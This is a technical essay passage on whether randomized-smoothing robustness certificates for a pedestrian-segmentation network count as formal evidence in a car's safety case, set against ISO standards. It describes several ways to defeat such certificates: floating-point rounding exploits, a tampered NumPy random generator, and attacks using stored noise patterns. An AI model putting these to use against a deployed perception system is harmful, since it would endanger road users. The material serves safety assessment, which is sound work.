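At this noise level, a radius of 0.5 requires a true vote share of at least 84%. If a network trained without noise had such a share on 58% of images, 100,000 noisy runs would have detected it on nearly all of them, but the runs detected it on only 0.2% of images. The 58% therefore can't describe the majority vote of a network like that one, and the certificates are not valid for it. The gap on CIFAR-10 is similar, with 81.1% against 0.8% at the same radius. The method is faster, but its certificates apply to a simplified model of the network.

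Step 1 would also take much more computation for a segmenter. The method needs the variance of every class score, and each variance depends on how that score responds to every pixel value. A full Cityscapes frame has about 40 million scores. Computing a separate derivative for each would require far more work than 100 noisy runs, and the obvious shortcut, estimating the variances from random perturbations, would reintroduce sampling.

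## Whether a smoothing certificate counts as formal evidence in a car's safety case

Before selling a self-driving car, a carmaker prepares a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the remaining risk is acceptably low. Suppose a supplier offers the carmaker a segmenter for finding pedestrians and includes SegCertify's published Cityscapes results in the evidence. These results use σ = 0.25, τ = 0.75 and α = 0.001, with 100 noisy runs on each of 200 street images. The smoothed network labels 89% of pixels correctly with a certificate out to a radius of 0.17, and it leaves 7% unlabeled. The supplier calls this formal proof of robustness.

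The carmaker has to decide whether to file the results as proof or as test data. A proof settles every case it covers, while test data only support an estimate. Five documents bear on the decision:

| Document | Status | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Standard, second edition 2018 | Malfunctions due to faults in a car's electronics and software |
| ISO 21448 | Standard, 2022 | Functions that work as designed but not well enough |
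| ISO/PAS 8800 | Publicly available specification, December 2024 | AI elements in vehicles, extending the two standards above |
| ISO/IEC 24029-2 | Standard, August 2023 | Formal methods for assessing the robustness of neural networks |
| ISO/IEC 24029-3 | Draft | Statistical methods for the same purpose |

### The road-vehicle standards

Under ISO 26262, engineers rate each hazardous event by its severity, how often the situation arises and how easily a driver could avert the harm. The rating gives an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) from A to D, with D the strictest. AbsInt, a maker of code-analysis tools, notes that Part 6 of the standard lists formal verification among the methods for verifying software units. The 2018 edition recommends it only at levels C and D, and recommends requirements-based tests more strongly at every level. Even a complete proof is therefore optional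 under ISO 26262, and a supplier would gain little under the standard from having a smoothing certificate accepted as formal verification.

NVIDIA's *Traceability to ISO 26262* shows the kind of formal evidence an assessor is used to seeing. Engineers write a software unit's requirements as contracts in SPARK, a restricted form of the Ada programming language. A tool then proves that the code fulfils the contracts and cannot cause run-time errors. NVIDIA trusts these proofs enough to exempt proven code from its limit on routine complexity.

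Nobody can write such a contract for finding pedestrians, because no formula describes how a pedestrian looks in pixels. SegCertify checks a precise property, that a label stays the same near one image, but this covers only a small part of the requirement. The code around the network, however, counts votes, computes p-values and applies Holm's correction. These steps all have exact specifications, so the supplier could prove them in the same way as NVIDIA.

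ISO 21448 suits the segmenter better, since a missed pedestrian is rarely due to a fault. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes the standard as a framework for arguing that a function's shortcomings pose no unreasonable risk, one that includes verification, validation and activities once the cars are on the road. The shortcomings that matter are failures in glare, in rain or with unusual clothing, and the certificate covers almost none of this variation. Even sensor noise with a standard deviation of one grey level changes a full frame by an ℓ2 norm of about 9.8, which is 58 times the certified radius, so two photographs of the same motionless street taken a moment apart would lie outside each other's guarantee.

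The certificate covers a tiny change to the input in the worst possible direction, which in practice means an attack. Attacks on vehicles mainly fall under a separate cybersecurity standard, ISO/SAE 21434, so the supplier's results may belong in the cybersecurity case instead of the safety case.

ISO/PAS 8800 deals with AI directly but sets no fixed weight for this kind of evidence. ISO (2024) explains that AI applications are too varied, and the technology changes too quickly, for detailed requirements. The document sets out principles that each project uses to build its own assurance argument, with clauses on categories of evidence and the role of quantitative targets. It does not cover specific methods, such as deep neural networks, in detail. The weight of a SegCertify result therefore depends on what the carmaker can justify to an assessor.

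The justification needs a target, which may not exist. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) points out that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes someone has already broken down the acceptable risk of the whole vehicle into error rates for the AI component. No such breakdown exists for level 3 systems, which drive by themselves but can ask the driver to take over. Without it, the carmaker can't tell whether 89% of pixels is enough, or whether an α of 0.001 is small enough.

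SegCertify fits more easily into Assurance 2.0, which is an approach to safety arguments, not a standard. Assurance 2.0 calls for a probabilistic treatment of evidence and an explicit list of "defeaters", the reasons why an argument might fail. A stated failure probability suits the probabilistic treatment well, and the certificate's known gaps would be listed as defeaters.

### Proof in part 2, sampling in part 3

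The ISO/IEC 24029 series comes closest to settling the question. Part 1, a technical report, recommends a combination of statistical, formal and empirical methods, according to a summary by Nemko, a testing company. In the introduction to part 2, ISO/IEC (2023) accept that statistical analysis can demonstrate robustness, but add that "proving it requires some form of formal analysis". They describe a classical formal method in three steps:

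1. Define a model that captures every possible behaviour of the system.
2. State the requirement mathematically.
3. Use a formal method to check the requirement, which gives a proof, a counterexample or an inconclusive result. Examples are a solver, model checking (a search through the system's possible states) and abstract interpretation (which computes bounds on many behaviours at once).

SegCertify does step 2 but not step 1, because it uses only the network's outputs. At step 3 it returns a certificate or an abstention, never a counterexample, and there is a small chance that the certificate is false. The table of contents of part 2 lists no sampling method among the applicable methods.

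The 2022 draft of part 2 also distinguishes local properties, which concern the surroundings of one test image, from global properties, which hold for all possible inputs. A drawback of local properties is that their guarantees do not extend to other samples (ISO/IEC, 2022). This drawback applies to SegCertify and equally to deterministic verification of an image network, which also usually concerns local properties.

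An assessor would look for sampling in Part 3, which is not finished. ISO/IEC (2025) is a draft from December 2025, which BSI made available in Britain in February as *BS ISO/IEC 24029-3* (2026). Voting on the draft has closed, according to the ISO/IEC status page, but the wording may still change and nobody has to follow it yet.

The draft never mentions randomized smoothing, but three of its methods resemble it. The first adds Gaussian noise to the inputs and measures how much performance drops, which is SegCertify's sampling without the theorem. The second estimates a lower bound on the smallest perturbation that changes a decision, which is what a certified radius is. ISO/IEC advise using these estimates only to compare networks, not as an absolute measure of robustness. The third, statistical reliability engineering, estimates the probability that a network violates a robustness property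 and compares it with a limit set beforehand. In discussing this method, the draft contrasts sampling with formal verification and describes the statistical approaches as "not sound".

That description fits the sampling methods of Hashemi and colleagues and Liu and colleagues better than it fits smoothing. With smoothing, only the vote estimate can be wrong, and the theorem covers every perturbation within the radius. Still, if the carmaker had to file the results under one part of the series, it would have to choose part 3.

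### The case for "formal" and the case against

The supplier can reasonably argue that the certificate is formal evidence. The radius follows from the vote share by a theorem that holds for any network design. The vote share is an estimate, but the supplier can make the chance of error, α, as small as it likes. Deterministic verifiers can also be wrong because their code contains bugs, and an α of one in ten trillion could well be smaller than the chance of such an error.

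Formal methods also include a sampling technique called statistical model checking. It simulates a system many times and uses a hypothesis test to decide whether the system satisfies a formally stated property with at least a given probability. Researchers use it on systems too large to search exhaustively, and they use smoothing on large networks for the same reason.

The precedent only partly helps the supplier, because statistical model checking produces a statement with a confidence level, which its users don't usually call a proof. ISO/IEC seem to make the same distinction. Part 2 includes reachability analysis, which works out the states a system can reach, as a formal method. The draft of part 3 includes a version based on estimation, which gives the probability that a program reaches a certain state.

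Unlike a sound verifier, however, SegCertify can issue a false certificate. Its sampling procedure is sound only with probability at least 1 − α, and no finite number of runs brings α to zero.

A more serious problem in practice is that each certificate covers one image. Extending the result from 200 certified images to the road takes statistics, and a sample of 200 supports only a weak conclusion. Suppose that all 200 met some criterion, for example that at least 80% of each pedestrian's pixels were correct and certified. If the images were a random sample of the frames the car will meet, the carmaker could conclude with 95% confidence that at least 98.5% of frames meet the criterion. At 30 frames per second, the other 1.5% could amount to a failing frame about every two seconds. Reducing α does not narrow this gap, and a deterministic verifier that checked the same 200 images would leave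 the same gap.

The carmaker should also check which network the car will run. If the noisy runs take too much computation and the car runs the base network instead, the certificates don't apply, because they cover only the smoothed network. Converting the network for the car's chip raises a similar issue. The draft of part 3 recommends using statistical methods to check that the network still meets its robustness thresholds after a change in arithmetic or software.

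Sampling is a good reason not to call the certificate "formal", but it is the easiest of these problems to make negligible. The choice of images and network matters far more to the value of the evidence. Deterministic tools would satisfy the definition in part 2, but they still cover only limited cases. *IoUCert* (Brückner, Mercado and colleagues, 2026) verifies variants of SSD, YOLOv2 and YOLOv3, but only for the position of the box in a setting with a single object.

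### A word that researchers use in two ways

The supplier could cite published papers to support the word "formal". *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* calls smoothing's ℓ2 guarantees "formal" in its opening sentence and uses the word throughout.

Other researchers distinguish randomized smoothing from formal verification. Massena and colleagues list formal verification, randomized smoothing and Lipschitz networks as three competing approaches. Liu and colleagues reserve "formal verification" for checking that a property holds for all inputs in a set. Cullen and colleagues divide certification methods into exact and high-probability ones, and put smoothing in the second group.

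*Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards* (Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson, 2023) distinguishes between the meanings of "certified" in computer security and machine learning. In computer security, a certified program has a proof that it does exactly what its designers intended. A certified compiler, for example, always translates legal code correctly or reports an error. Many machine learning certificates are only probabilistic and cover a small region around one input.

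In papers on smoothing, "formal" tends to distinguish a theorem from a heuristic such as adversarial training, while in papers on verification it distinguishes certainty from sampling. Both uses make sense, but a safety assessor will almost certainly read the word in the second way, so "probabilistic certificate with 99.9% confidence per image" would be a better description for the supplier's letter. The method also needs checking even when a certificate is described as formal. The Laplace-bridged certificates are described that way in their paper, but they leave out the error of their own approximation.

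### False certificates per hour

A car that certified every frame at 30 frames a second would certify 108,000 frames an hour. At α = 0.001, up to 108 of those frames, on average, could contain at least one falsely certified pixel. By comparison, the ISO 26262 target at ASIL D is for random hardware failures to violate a safety goal fewer than 10⁻⁸ times an hour, or once in 100 million hours. Matching that figure would require an α of about 10⁻¹³ per frame.

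This sounds out of reach, but the minimum number of runs grows only with the logarithm of 1/α:

| α per frame | False certificates allowed | Least runs at τ = 0.75 | Least runs at τ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 108 an hour | 75 | 419 |
| 10⁻⁶ | one in 9 hours | 99 | 554 |
| 10⁻⁹ | one in 9,300 hours | 123 | 688 |
| 10⁻¹³ | one in 93 million hours | 155 | 868 |

Making false certificates ten billion times rarer about doubles the number of runs needed. At these minimums a pixel passes only if every run agrees, but the comparison is similar at more practical settings. With 100 runs and α = 0.001, a pixel needs 98 votes to pass. With α = 10⁻¹³, a pixel with the same 98% share passes with about 205 runs. Even before this doubling, a car can't do the required number of runs.

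The actual rate is also lower than 108 false certificates an hour. Even in the worst case for the test, where the true share of every pixel in every frame is exactly 0.75, the chance of 98 or more votes is 1.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ per pixel, or about 43 false certificates an hour. The real number should be much smaller, because road and sky have shares far above the threshold and the doubtful pixels at the edges of objects mostly have shares well below it.

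False certificates are also much more likely to be slightly wrong than badly wrong. If each vote on a pixel is equally likely to be "person" or "road", so that a tiny perturbation could change its label, the probability that "person" gets 98 of 100 votes is about 4 × 10⁻²⁷.

The supplier's own results need a different calculation because they cover a fixed set of 200 images. With α = 0.001 per image, the confidence that all 200 sets of certificates are true is only about 82%. Lowering α to 0.000005 per image would raise this to 99.9%. The minimum number of runs would rise from 75 to 94, so the supplier could still use 100, but a pixel would need all 100 votes. Slightly more than 100 runs would be sensible.

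### From a false certificate to an accident

A false certificate does no harm by itself, because it doesn't change the label on a frame that nobody has attacked. It can lead to harm only if an attacker adds a perturbation whose size falls between the pixel's true radius and the stated one. The attacker can't tell which frames have false certificates, because the noise is new each time. The wrong label also has to cover enough of a pedestrian in the car's path to hide that person, and it has to last for more than one frame. At 50 km/h the car travels less than half a metre between frames, so a planner that tracks objects over time can usually ignore a single bad frame.

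Far more dangerous errors can happen even when every certificate is true. In the supplier's results, about 4% of pixels, or some 84,000 per frame, have a certificate for the wrong label. If those pixels include a pedestrian, the certificate guarantees that small perturbations won't correct the mistake. Blank pixels are another danger that α doesn't measure. Reducing wrong labels and blank pixels would therefore do more for safety than lowering α to 10⁻¹³.

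The target of 10⁻⁸ is only a rough comparison, because it applies to hardware, whose parts fail at random at rates that engineers can measure. ISO 26262 sets no such rate for software, because a bug is either there or not, and the standard relies on the development process to keep bugs out. A false certificate happens at random, like a hardware failure, but a failed chip can be dangerous on any drive, while a false certificate is dangerous only in combination with an attack. By that measure, 10⁻¹³ is probably much stricter than necessary. The comparison still shows that the sampling need not be the weak point of the safety case.

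### Where an implementation can break the proof

An α of 10⁻¹³ means little if the program that computes the certificate is more likely than that to depart from the theorem, which it can do in four known ways.

Rounding can make a smoothing certificate wrong. The theorem is about real numbers, but computers store numbers with limited precision, so a noisy copy can keep traces of the original image. Suppose a pixel has the value 0.50 and the computer can only draw noise in steps of 0.01. Every noisy copy then has two decimals. If an attacker changes the value to 0.505, every noisy copy has a 5 in the third decimal place. A base network could return "person" when the third decimal is zero and "road" otherwise. After 1,000 unanimous votes for "person" at σ = 0.25, the certified radius would be 0.62, even though a change of 0.005 flips every vote.

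The same thing can happen with floating-point numbers, the usual format, although their steps are much finer. Voráček and Hein, in *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetics*, constructed a case with a certified radius of 1.26 and an adversarial example at a distance of 0.8. Jin and others had shown in 2022 that rounding errors let attackers succeed inside certified regions. With ordinary floating-point noise, the guarantee therefore rests on an assumption that the network does not depend on the last digits of a pixel value. That is likely true of an ordinary segmenter, but the theorem's great advantage is that it needs no assumptions about the network. Voráček and Hein propose a way of sampling the noise that restores the guarantee at about the same speed, and a supplier who claims a proof should use something like it.

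The second is the noise source. Computers usually produce noise with a pseudo-random generator, which calculates a long sequence of numbers from a starting value, the seed. Dahiya and colleagues tampered with PCG64, the default generator in the widely used NumPy library. A standard routine turns each 64-bit output into Gaussian noise, using some bits to select a slice of the bell curve, one to set the sign, and the rest to select a position within the slice. Changing one bit in every 64 could overstate or understate robustness by a factor of up to 81. The randomness tests recommended by NIST, the US standards agency, did not detect the change at their default settings.

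This attack requires access to the supplier's software, so it is mainly a supply-chain risk. A poor random number generator could also distort the noise without any tampering, though presumably by much less than a deliberate attack. Dahiya and colleagues note that engineers rarely check how close their noise is to a Gaussian. A safety case could include that check, along with the generator's name and version.

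The third is reusing noise. Drawing fresh noise for 6.3 million pixel values takes time, so a supplier might store 100 noise patterns and use them for every frame. If the supplier chose the patterns independently of the images, each frame's certificates are still false with a probability of at most α. But the errors are no longer independent between frames. An unlucky set of patterns can produce false certificates on many similar frames in a row, and tracking objects from frame to frame no longer helps against them.

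An attacker who obtains the stored noise patterns has a much bigger advantage. A vote over 100 known patterns is a deterministic function, so the attacker can search for an image that makes the wrong class win. The certificate guarantees that the majority over all possible noise doesn't change, but the car acts on those 100 votes. A predictable seed gives an attacker the same advantage.

The fourth problem, and the one an assessor is most likely to meet, is repeated testing. If the supplier recertifies an image with new noise whenever too many pixels are blank, and keeps the best of ten attempts, the chance of a false certificate rises to as much as ten times α. The remedy is to fix the number of runs and attempts before starting, and to record the seeds so that an assessor can reproduce the results.

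Cullen and colleagues suggest learning from differential privacy, a field that adds noise to statistics to protect the people in the data. In 2012 Ilya Mironov found that textbook floating-point code for generating this noise violated the privacy guarantee. Researchers in the field later built OpenDP, a shared library whose code and proofs are rigorously checked. Nothing comparable seems to exist for smoothing, and Cullen and colleagues consider certification research to be still at a low level of technological readiness.

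### Whether a certificate makes a car more secure

In a position paper, Cullen and colleagues argue more broadly that certified robustness does not yet amount to security. An attacked image can also receive a certificate, so they conclude that the only reliable and actionable information from a certification method is the absence of a certificate.

That goes too far for the pedestrian segmenter, because Cullen and colleagues accept that the prediction stays constant if the attacker's budget is within the certified radius. Such an attacker therefore cannot have changed a certified label. But the carmaker has no reason to believe that an attacker would stay within 0.17, and Cullen and colleagues' criticism is hard to answer on this point. A certificate in one norm can fail to limit attacks measured in another, and rotations and shifts usually fall outside the certificates in every norm.

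They also warn that certificates can help attackers. An attacker who knows the published radius can skip the region inside it, which contains no adversarial examples, as their own earlier attack did. They recommend giving certificates only to people with trusted access to the model. A supplier can do this easily because safety cases are usually confidential. Keeping the information private is harder if the car visibly brakes for blank pixels, because an attacker could learn from its behaviour where the votes are close.

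The paper's main concern is that someone who reads "guaranteed" may drop other protections or stop improving the network, turning the certificate into what the paper calls security theatre. The theorem does not prevent this. The supplier's cover letter is a good example of how it starts, because an engineer who reads "formal proof of robustness" will not think of a radius smaller than the camera's noise.

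Cullen and colleagues agree with the reply that any certificate is an improvement, even if it doesn't give complete security, but they expect the false sense of safety to outweigh the benefit. They also consider the reply that today's methods are for technical users, and that making them easy to understand can come later. They answer that technical users also need to know the limits, especially in industries that rely on AI, and that non-technical colleagues may overestimate what a certificate means.

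The first reply seems stronger than they allow, at least in the car industry. Assessors there are used to evidence with a narrow scope, and they don't approve a brake on the basis of one test. A certificate is most likely to mislead when it is presented without its conditions. The supplier can prevent this by stating the radius in grey levels, the network, the failure probability for the whole set of images and the results for pedestrians alone. The pedestrian results would change an assessor's view most, because the 89% in the cover letter is an average over pixels, most of them road, buildings and sky. The same experiment gives only 65% when each class counts equally.

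Certificates may be more useful for comparing networks than for approving one. Cullen and colleagues accept that certified radii might help to rank risks, but they regard this as a heuristic. ISO/IEC give similar advice in the draft of part 3 for estimates of the smallest harmful perturbation. A carmaker could ask several suppliers to run SegCertify on the same images with the same settings, and compare the shares of pedestrian pixels that are correct and certified. The comparison would not need a risk target for the whole vehicle, and a few false certificates would hardly affect it. It would favour networks that recognise pedestrians through heavy noise. That is probably a good sign even if the car never runs the smoothed version, but ordinary tests in rain and darkness would have to confirm it.
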